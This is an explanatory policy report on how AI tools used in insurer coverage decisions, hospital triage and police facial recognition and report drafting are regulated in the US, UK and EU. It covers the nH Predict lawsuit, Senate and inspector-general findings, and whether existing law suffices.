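# Regulating High-Consequence AI Decisions in Healthcare Management and Policing

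## The decisions, the systems and the regulators

Health insurers, hospitals and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which treatments to pay for, which patient to see first, and whom to stop or arrest. Many of these are high-consequence decisions, meaning they affect a person's care, coverage, liberty or treatment by police, can do serious harm, and are hard to reverse. Usually the software produces a score, a match or a draft, and a person then makes the formal decision. Much of the regulation in both fields concerns what happens between those two steps.

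In a typical coverage denial, an older patient leaves hospital for a nursing facility, and the insurer's software predicts the length of the stay by comparing the patient with earlier patients. If the prediction is sixteen days, that date prompts a review, a clinician working for the insurer signs the denial, and the insurer stops paying around day sixteen, over the objection of the patient's doctor.

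In a typical police stop using facial recognition, a camera films people on a high street and software compares each face with a list of wanted people. If a face resembles an entry closely enough, the software alerts nearby officers. An officer looks at the two images and decides whether to approach the person, who may only look like the suspect.

### Systems in healthcare management

Prior authorization is approval that a doctor or hospital must get from a payer before giving a treatment, or risk not being paid. It can steer patients away from unproven or needlessly expensive treatment, but it can also delay or block care they need, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026*. The process is well suited to automation because there are many requests and each needs documentation, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), a guide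 from the US health policy research organisation KFF.

The best public evidence on how insurers use such tools is *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. For the survey, 16 states questioned 93 insurers between October 2024 and January 2025. One insurer described software from a contractor, Cohere Health, that turns faxed records into structured text and extracts details such as the clinical reason for the request. The software then uses past cases that clinicians had reviewed to estimate the probability that the request is medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition justifies the treatment. It approves the request if the probability is above a preset level. Another insurer described a model that approves requests or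 passes them to a human reviewer, but never denies them.

The same pattern, in which machines approve requests and people deny them, appears throughout the answers. NAIC staff wrote in their summary that 12 percent of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations, but the detailed figures are lower. Of the 76 companies that answered for individual major medical insurance, nine used, planned or were exploring such a tool, and only four of those had put one into production. For approvals, the figures were 52 and 29. The data are self-reported and nearly two years old, but the states had promised not to use the answers to judge compliance, so companies had less reason to slant them.

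The US government also runs a review of this kind in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states. Six private companies use AI to check requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, against Medicare's coverage rules. If the result is a refusal, a licensed clinician must review the case and confirm that it fails the criteria, according to CMS's payment rules for the model. Financial Express pointed out that the clinician may still rely on the system's flag, a tendency known as automation bias.

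Later in a patient's care, Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare, use length-of-stay prediction to estimate how long the patient will need a hospital bed or nursing facility. CMS permits the estimate but forbids plans to rely on it alone when they end or approve a service, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024). The plan must consider the individual's condition, history and clinical notes and the supervising physician's recommendations. The restriction is sensible because the prediction is based on how long similar patients stayed, and a patient who heals more slowly than they did may need a longer stay.

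Deterioration alerts warn hospital staff that a patient is getting worse. The software recalculates a risk score as new vital signs and laboratory results reach the record, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score gets too high. Many of these tools look for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within hours or days. In May 2026 the developer Bayesian Health announced the first US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. Hospitals had already used sepsis-prediction software for years.

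Triage systems sort patients by urgency or by the kind of care they need. *Trustworthy AI in Health*, by Colbert, Druga and colleagues, describes Limbic Access, a chatbot on the website of the English National Health Service's talking-therapy programme. It asks people structured questions about their mental health and helps classify the referral before a clinician is involved. Other tools rank X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation of NHS services in England, found that staff were supposed to read each image themselves before looking at the AI's reading. Even so, a tool that moves urgent cases up the queue affects patients before anyone opens a scan.

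Insurers and health systems also score whole populations to find the people most likely to be hospitalized and offer them extra help. KFF describes a commercial algorithm that gave Black patients the same risk scores as less sick White patients, because its designers had used past health spending as a stand-in for need and the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable conditions.

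### Systems in policing

Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by and compares them at once with a watchlist. According to the *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, ten forces in England and Wales had used it by December 2025. The system deletes the image immediately if it finds no match, and an officer decides what to do about a possible match. The Home Office credits the technology with 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from the technology, so national totals are harder to find.

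A correct facial recognition match identifies a person but does not establish grounds for arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The system had apparently identified the other 79 correctly, but officers found no grounds to arrest them.

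Retrospective facial recognition is a search made after the event. An investigator submits an image of an unknown person, typically from CCTV or a phone, and the software compares it with custody photographs of people the police have previously arrested. British police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database alone. Two forces were also using a phone app that lets officers check a person's identity on the street against custody photographs.

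Crime prediction systems are either place-based or person-based. Place-based systems use records of past offences to estimate where crime is likely, and commanders use the resulting maps to direct patrols. These maps do not identify suspects, but they affect who encounters the police. Person-based systems assign risk scores to named individuals. EU law is strictest about these individual scores. The European Commission's guide to the EU's AI Act lists predictive policing of individuals based solely on profiling among the banned practices.

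Report-drafting software differs from the systems above because it produces prose. Draft One, sold by the police equipment company Axon, turns body-camera audio into a draft narrative, which the officer edits and signs. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, Draft One is based on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a rival product from Truleo is based on Amazon's Bedrock service. The software does not recommend arrests, but courts rely on police reports when they decide whether to hold someone in jail.

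That link has already caused problems in Arizona. Police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman on November 12, 2026 and filed a Draft One report. A court commissioner found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because nobody had explained how much of the narrative the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge for other reasons, mainly that the alleged facts did not show a fear of imminent injury. In an earlier drink-driving case, he had released the suspect because he could not tell whether the officer or the software had written the allegations. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, by the local television station ABC15, covers both rulings. Gilbert police told the station that they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue.

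### Decision support, scores and errors

Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. In an automated decision, the software's output takes effect without anyone considering the case. One product can do both. For example, a prior-authorization system can approve easy requests automatically and send the others to a clinician with a summary.

NAIC asked insurers to divide their algorithms between automation, "augmentation" (the model suggests an answer to a person) and support (the model supplies information only). Of 84 companies, 54 put the automated share at zero and 21 put it at 5 percent. These figures count algorithms, so they don't show what share of decisions is automated. A single approval model can handle more requests than all of an insurer's other models together. One respondent raised a similar objection, asking whether to count decisions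 by number or by impact.

Most of these systems score each case by how strongly it resembles what the system is designed to detect. The alert threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or returns a match. A false positive is a case the system flags wrongly, and a false negative is one it misses.

Suppose a hospital uses software to score 1,000 patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and 50 of them will develop it (these numbers are invented). With the threshold at 60, the system flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 who will not develop sepsis. That makes 10 false negatives and 95 false positives, a false positive rate of 10 percent. Lowering the threshold to 40 might catch 47 of the 50, but would also flag 285 patients who will not develop sepsis. The software does not change, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many missed cases to accept for fewer false alarms.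 The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the condition is.

Who is harmed by a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system is designed to detect. In live facial recognition, a false positive affects an innocent passer-by, and a false negative means a wanted person goes undetected. In a model built to recognise requests that deserve approval, a false positive costs the insurer money, while a false negative sends a justified request to manual review and makes the patient wait. A rule that only limits false positives would therefore protect the public from facial recognition errors, but in insurance approvals it would protect the insurer.

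### Who regulates what

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Broadly, a tool that analyses medical images or signals needs FDA oversight, while one that offers options to a clinician and makes its reasoning clear usually does not, according to a lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. CMS sets the coverage rules for Medicare Advantage plans and, through WISeR, uses AI review in its own programme, so it is both a regulator and a deployer.

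State insurance regulators oversee other private insurers. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that about half the states have adopted NAIC's model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and that twelve began testing a common set of examination questions in March 2026. But the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act shields most private employers' self-insured health plans from state insurance law, according to Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules*.

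As of May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, and state legislatures had acted instead (Holland & Knight, 2026). Arizona, California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas are among the states that now restrict how payers use AI in coverage decisions. The Trump administration has recommended that federal AI policy override many state laws, which could undo some of these restrictions, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

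American policing has no counterpart to the FDA. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson notes that Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Elsewhere, much is left to judges like the commissioner in Arizona. Courts matter in healthcare too. Patients in a Minnesota class action allege that UnitedHealthcare overrode their doctors with an AI model it knew was wrong 90 percent of the time. In February 2025, a federal judge let the contract claims go ahead without ruling on whether the allegation is true.

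In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices, and Limbic Access holds a UK device certificate. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law across all sectors, including the police. A Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner oversees parts of police practice. The government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) that it plans to merge existing oversight roles into one independent body with powers to enforce standards.

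The European Union's AI Act covers both sectors and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses whether a person can receive a medical treatment, as well as police tools that estimate a person's risk of offending. Medical software must also satisfy the EU's separate device rules, which require a CE certificate. Vara, a German system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, has this certificate.

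### Approval first or adoption first

Medicine has long tested products before doctors may use them, and device regulators have extended this practice to software. Police have mostly adopted technology before there were rules for it. British police have had a national retrospective facial recognition tool since 2014 and, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, have tried live systems since 2015. The government began consulting on a specific law for facial recognition in December 2025 and committed to one in November 2026.

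The Home Office maintains that the police had a legal basis all along, in common law and in data protection, equality and human rights legislation, but concedes that this is a patchwork. It says a resident of Croydon in south London who wanted to understand the cameras on the local high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own papers. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that the government is expanding live facial recognition before the promised safeguards are in place, and wants a halt until they are. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called the plan an important step but asked what powers and resources the new body would have.

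The contrast between the sectors is weaker on the administrative side of healthcare. Software that reviews claims is generally not a medical device, and KFF describes insurers, physicians and hospitals adopting AI "without substantial federal intervention". WISeR started about six months after CMS announced it. One of its contractors, Innovaccer, warned beforehand that it had not had time for full testing with doctors and hospitals, and planned to approve requests automatically until its system was ready. The warning became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

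Some hospital software is also used without prior approval. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build for their own use, so that these models are neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

In the EU, regulation comes before use for police systems too. The AI Act requires developers to assess a high-risk police system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. It also bans law enforcement from using live facial recognition in public places unless the member state has first passed a law allowing one of a few narrow exceptions.

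## Deciding whether a specific rule is needed and who should make it

General law already applies to most of these systems. An insurer has to honour its contracts, a police officer needs legal grounds for an arrest, and a British public body must consider how its methods affect people of different races, whether or not software is involved. Anyone proposing a specific rule needs a reason to think general law will miss errors or catch them too late.

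### Five questions about general law

The need for a specific rule depends partly on how bad the harm is and whether it can be undone. A court can order an insurer to repay a nursing bill, but it cannot give back weeks of rehabilitation that a patient missed. Police can release a wrongly arrested person, but they cannot undo the night that person spent in a cell. Where money would fully compensate for the harm, a lawsuit afterwards may be enough without a specific rule.

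Competition disciplines a company when its customers can leave, so the case for a specific rule is stronger when people cannot go elsewhere. A patient recovering from a broken hip cannot realistically shop for another insurer, and a person on the street cannot choose a different police force.

Whether a specific rule is needed depends partly on whether the deployer gains from errors. A hospital that misses sepsis has a sicker patient to treat and may face a lawsuit, so its interests roughly match the patient's. An insurer that wrongly refuses a nursing stay keeps the money. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*. Police gain nothing from arresting the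 wrong person, but they bear little of the harm when they stop one.

Whether a specific rule is needed depends partly on whether anyone can see the errors. An insurer that approves too many claims will notice in its accounts, but a wrong denial comes to light only if the patient appeals.

The case for a specific rule is stronger when one system can repeat the same error across thousands of cases. A badly chosen setting affects every case that passes through the software, whereas a careless reviewer affects only one caseload. Correcting the setting also corrects every later case. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Cigna members asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million people in a suit over an automated tool that they say unlawfully denied their claims.

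The questions about gain and visibility deserve the most weight. General law relies mostly on complaints, so it is weakest where the injured person does not know about the error and the organisation that does know profits from it. Denials of post-acute care (care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay) do badly on all five questions and are the best-documented example in healthcare.

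### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a length-of-stay tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients and estimates how much care the patient will need, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against the company. A group of Medicare Advantage members and their families sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of insurers.

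The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the tool decide in place of doctors. They also allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. The complaint cites reporting by the health news site STAT for the staff targets, and no court has tested that evidence.

The suit's two most quoted numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The "90% error rate" is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that are reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can infer little about unchallenged denials from this figure. It also covers whole decisions, which a prediction may have influenced heavily or not at all. The complaint's other figure, that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace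 insurance, which covers a different population. Medicare Advantage patients appeal a far larger share of denials, though still a minority.

UnitedHealth denies the central claim. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesman said in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group again rejected the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and argued that the case should not proceed as a class action.

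No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) took the allegations as true, as judges must at that stage. It dismissed five of the seven claims and kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, and how much the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. The source code stays private. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

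The case is still some way from trial. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification and set a trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. Even on that schedule, a court would hear the evidence more than five years after Lokken's injury. The dates may have moved since. The same court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on September 1 Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts until October 14 and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

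### The Senate report on post-acute care

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) offers firmer evidence because it draws on more than 280,000 pages of the insurers' own documents. These came from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees. It is a majority staff report, so it presents only the Democrats' reading.

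UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. For skilled nursing facilities, the 2022 rate was nine times the 2019 rate. The pandemic probably doesn't explain that increase, since 2019 came before it and the government was still relaxing some admission requirements in 2022.

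It is harder to tell whether software caused the rise. In early 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee discussed a model that had shortened reviews in testing and also increased denials. According to the minutes, denials increased because of "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If that is correct, the tool made reviews more accurate. A patient's lawyer would read the same explanation as a sign that the tool nudged reviewers towards denial. Only an independent check of the newly denied cases could show which reading is right.

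Other findings suggest financial motives more than automation. In a May 2019 presentation, CVS staff calculated that the company had saved more than $660 million the previous year by denying requests for inpatient facilities. When CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", it concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after its medical directors trained reviewers to assess such requests. The Senate staff had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests, but they called the data troubling "regardless of whether" software or human discretion had produced the denials.

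Later figures support that caution. MedCity News (2026) reports that in June 2024 UnitedHealth denied 71 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while insurers outside the three largest denied 42 percent and 41 percent. In the Minnesota case, Elkins accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of facility, so the disputed algorithm played no part in these high denial rates.

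### The case for specific rules

Supporters of specific rules argue that an algorithm may in effect be making the decision even when a human formally makes it. The Senate staff warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendation even when the insurer uses the software only to approve requests. The staff recommended that CMS write rules to keep predictive tools from having undue influence on reviewers, collect denial figures for each type of care, and audit insurers whose denial rates jump.

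The Minnesota plaintiffs also argue that an appeal can restore one patient's coverage but does not let the patient challenge the process that produced the denial. They allege that UnitedHealth staff refuse to give nH Predict reports to patients and doctors, saying the information is proprietary. If so, patients have to appeal denials without seeing the reasoning behind them.

In policing, the argument is as much about consent as about error. Campaigners who want safeguards first, such as Big Brother Watch, can point out that people walking past a camera have not agreed to be scanned and may never learn that they were.

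### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents reply that existing law already covers the conduct that worries people. UnitedHealth argued in Minnesota that federal Medicare rules govern how its plans make coverage decisions, and Tunheim agreed for five of the seven claims. A new AI rule on top of such rules could add paperwork and conflicting definitions without forbidding anything new.

They also point out that people make bad decisions without software. Humana's denials rose after training sessions, for example, and patients are also refused at facilities that do not use nH Predict. A rule that applies only to AI would not help those patients. It might also encourage an insurer to replace a predictive model with a rigid written guideline that produces the same denials. This is a strong objection to rules that cover only software, but it does not apply to a rule that covers the decision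 itself, whatever tools the insurer used.

A rule that delays useful software can also harm patients. In a 2023 American Medical Association survey, which the Senate staff cite, 78 percent of physicians said that prior authorization sometimes led patients to abandon treatment, and 24 percent said it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. Software that approves good requests quickly would help those patients. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, one tool cut six to ten minutes from each review, and saving six minutes on each of a million reviews would save 100,000 hours. If a rule holds up such a tool for a year, patients go without that help for a year. This argument against delay is much weaker for software that helps to refuse care.

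Rules also become outdated as technology changes. A rule written around numerical risk scores in 2019, when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, would not cover the language models that now draft police reports. Legislators can reduce this problem by regulating the decision itself and leaving technical details to a regulator, which can revise them faster.

Compliance costs burden small organisations the most. If an annual audit cost $500,000 (an invented figure), an insurer with 50 million members would pay one cent per member, and an insurer with 50,000 members would pay $10 per member. Medicare Advantage is already concentrated. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the three largest insurers' share of enrollment rose from 32 percent in 2008 to 58 percent in 2023. But those three denied requests for long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation at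 higher rates than their competitors did. A rule could exempt small insurers from the most expensive duties and still reach most of the members at risk.

### Benefits and how well anyone has measured them

The delay argument depends on AI doing some good, and the quality of the evidence for that differs sharply between the two sectors. The best healthcare result comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists working with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan without it. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group, with no more false alarms.

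Women in the AI group also had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. Earlier results from the same trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The trial measured detection and did not establish that fewer women died. Even so, any rule that kept a tool like this out of clinics would need a good reason, and medical device law already requires evidence before a hospital can buy one.

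The main figures for policing come from a pilot of live facial recognition cameras in Croydon. The Home Office credits the pilot with 173 arrests and a 10.5 percent fall in crime. Police might have found some of those people without the cameras. The fall in crime comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control area, so nobody can tell how much crime would have fallen anyway.

Several other things could have produced the drop in crime. Crime might have been falling across London. Police tend to choose places where crime is unusually high, and unusually high figures often drop back without any intervention. Live facial recognition also brings officers onto the street, and their presence may deter offenders whether or not the cameras work. Some offenders may have moved a few streets away.

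A control area would deal with part of this. To use two invented comparison figures, if crime in a similar district without cameras had fallen by 8 percent over the same months, the cameras could account for about 2.5 percentage points of the drop. If crime there had risen by 3 percent, they could account for about 13.5. The Swedish researchers did not have to guess, because random assignment made the two groups of women alike except for the screening method and chance differences. Police could get closer to that standard by listing suitable areas and drawing lots to decide which ones receive cameras first.

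The Croydon figures justify running a better test, but they are too weak to support the claim that a new rule would deprive the public of a proven 10.5 percent reduction in crime.

### Testing existing law on Medicare Advantage

The Medicare Advantage coverage rule is a fair test of the claim that ordinary law is enough, because CMS wrote it about coverage decisions in general. CMS issued it in April 2023, and its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2024. Plans may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that a service is medically necessary. They may apply their own internal criteria only where traditional Medicare's criteria are not fully established. Plans must also judge each patient individually, so an insurer that relies on a length-of-stay prediction alone violates the rule, whether or not the software counts as AI.

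The rule seems to have had some effect. Humana's finance chief told investors in January 2024 that the company expected to approve more inpatient requests because of the changes. But *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), found serious problems five months after the rule took effect. The inspectors examined requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care.

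Those companies denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the companies denied about 120, and about 98 of those denials were never appealed. Some of the 98 were surely correct, since the patients who appealed probably had better cases, and some appeals may have succeeded because a doctor sent in a missing document. But a reversal rate that high is hard to reconcile with careful first decisions, and the HHS OIG inspectors concluded that some patients were initially denied care they needed.

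naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent where insurers did the work themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. The insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The inspectors' summary doesn't mention algorithms, so these figures cannot show whether nH Predict was responsible.

Supervision appears to be the weak point, since the rule already forbids most of what critics complain about. In 2024 the Senate staff urged CMS to collect prior authorization data by type of care. In June 2026 the inspectors were still recommending that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the review's three other recommendations, including one to fix the breakdowns that led to the reversals. Without data on individual requests, a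 regulator has trouble finding the insurers or contractors that break the rule. The most useful addition would be a duty to report, which is a much smaller step than a new AI code.

Private lawsuits fill little of the gap. The Minnesota contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare told members in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about their care. Tunheim could compare that promise with the company's conduct without interpreting Medicare law. Members whose plan documents make no such promise would have no equivalent claim, so this protection depends on wording that the insurer writes.

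### Testing existing law on the police

A British court has already used general law to rule against a police force's use of AI. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in 2017 and 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed in its duty under equality law, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

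Defenders of existing law can fairly claim the case as a success. The judges found real faults by applying human rights, data protection and equality law, none of it written for facial recognition, and they did not have to ban the technology. But the ruling came more than two years after the events, and only because one man was willing to sue. The judges' view of what was missing binds the courts, but they did not supply the missing rules, such as those on who belongs on a watchlist. Five years later the Home Office was still describing the law as a patchwork.

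American constitutional law offers less. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, and the Arizona commissioner who gave limited weight to a partly AI-written police report was applying that ordinary standard. But judges see only the cases police bring to them, and people officers stop and release seldom get a hearing. People arrested following false facial recognition matches have had to sue afterward.

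Equality law leaves a wider gap in the United States than in Britain. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a government practice does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it harms one racial group more than another. The person suing must prove a discriminatory purpose. A police force could therefore use software that misidentifies Black people more often than White people without breaching that guarantee, as long as nobody intended the difference. British law requires the force to check for such differences. The case for a specific rule is therefore stronger in the United States, and the rule should include a duty to test software before use.

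### Who should write the rule

A sector regulator usually knows the work best. CMS understands how insurers review requests, pays the plans, and can amend its requirements without waiting for Congress, so it is the natural body to write rules for Medicare Advantage. But it can regulate only the programmes it runs, and it now uses AI review in its own WISeR pilot, which gives it a stake in the rules. American police have no comparable regulator, and the new British body will need an act of Parliament to get its powers.

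A legislature can write one law for all sectors, as the European Union did with the AI Act. This covers products that fall between agencies, such as claims software that is not a medical device, and gives developers one set of definitions. But a test suited to software that reads mammograms is of little use for assessing police watchlists, so each field still needs its own detailed rules. A single law works best when it sets common duties, such as testing and record-keeping, and gives sector regulators the power to write those rules.

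American states can move faster than Congress, and several have already restricted how payers use AI. They can also try different approaches and learn from each other. But federal law already preempts much of what they might do in health insurance.

### Federal preemption of state laws

Federal law already displaces, or preempts, much state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards supersede any state law or regulation on these plans, except state licensing and solvency laws. Until 2003, the Act preempted only state laws that were inconsistent with the federal standards. Congress removed that condition, so a state rule can now be preempted even if an insurer could easily comply with both the state and federal requirements.

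Tunheim dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California laws that broadly require insurers to use reasonable standards when evaluating insurance claims, because federal rules already prescribe how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. The federal appeals court above him allows some state laws that supplement general federal standards, but Tunheim found that the coverage rules were fairly specific and that nobody had shown coverage decisions to be a matter usually left to the states. Federal rules would probably also prevent a patient or regulator from applying a state law on AI in coverage decisions to a Medicare Advantage plan. Self-insured employer plans are largely out of reach too, so such a law would mainly apply to insurance that companies sell to individuals and to employers that do not insure themselves.

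The dispute over laws aimed specifically at AI is newer. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress had passed no such act for healthcare by May 2026. Anyone applying a state restriction needs to check whether Congress or a court has acted since then.

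Federal law is less likely to override state rules on police use of AI. The 2025 order told officials to exclude certain state laws from their proposal, including those on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. A state law limiting how its police use facial recognition would probably fall under that exclusion. American states therefore have the most freedom to act in policing, where no federal regulator oversees the use of AI, and the least in Medicare Advantage, where one already does.

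## Defining which systems the rule covers

A hospital needs to know whether a rule covers its sepsis software, and a police force needs to know whether the rule covers only its facial recognition cameras or also the software that drafts its reports. Legislators can define the scope by use, by product type or by the system's influence on the decision, and most rules combine these methods.

### Use, product type and influence

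A rule that defines its scope by use lists activities, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, and covers any software meant for them. This approach works well as technology changes, but the list omits any activity its drafters didn't think of, and companies can argue about which activity their software performs.

A rule can define its scope by product type, covering a category of goods such as medical devices. This approach suits regulators that inspect products before sale, and it lets developers know early which rules they must meet. However, much of the software used in insurance and policing belongs to no regulated category, and one product can have several uses.

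A rule can define its scope by how much the software's output affects the decision. This approach best fits the reason for regulating, since a score that nobody reads can do little harm. But it is the hardest to check from outside, because the output's effect depends on how reviewers behave.

The three methods can give different results for the same tool. A rule on coverage decisions would apply to nH Predict, the length-of-stay predictor in the Minnesota lawsuit, if UnitedHealthcare uses it for those decisions, but a rule on medical devices would not. Under an influence test, the result would depend on whether staff follow its estimates, which the parties are litigating.

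### The uses that the EU AI Act lists

The AI Act combines all three methods. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, and software intended for a listed use is high-risk unless it is exempt as a tool with little influence on decisions. A separate route covers regulated products, including medical devices.

The main guide to these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until July 23 and has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

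Three of the listed uses matter most for healthcare:

- deciding, as a public authority or on behalf of one, whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare, and granting, reducing or revoking those services
- assessing the risk of individual customers, or setting their prices, in life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients

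This list leaves a gap in health insurance, where American regulators are busiest. Software that helps an insurer decide whether to sell someone a health policy is high-risk, but the European Commission says software for managing claims is not, even if it checks whether a claim is valid or calculates how much to pay. The Commission concedes in its draft that the outcome "might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance".

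A private insurer could make the same argument about prior authorization, where it decides nearly the same question before treatment instead of after it. The insurer seems to have the better argument, because the draft's definition of risk assessment concerns a person's access to a policy and its terms. A patient's lawyer could reply that the definition is broad enough to include decisions on full or partial coverage.

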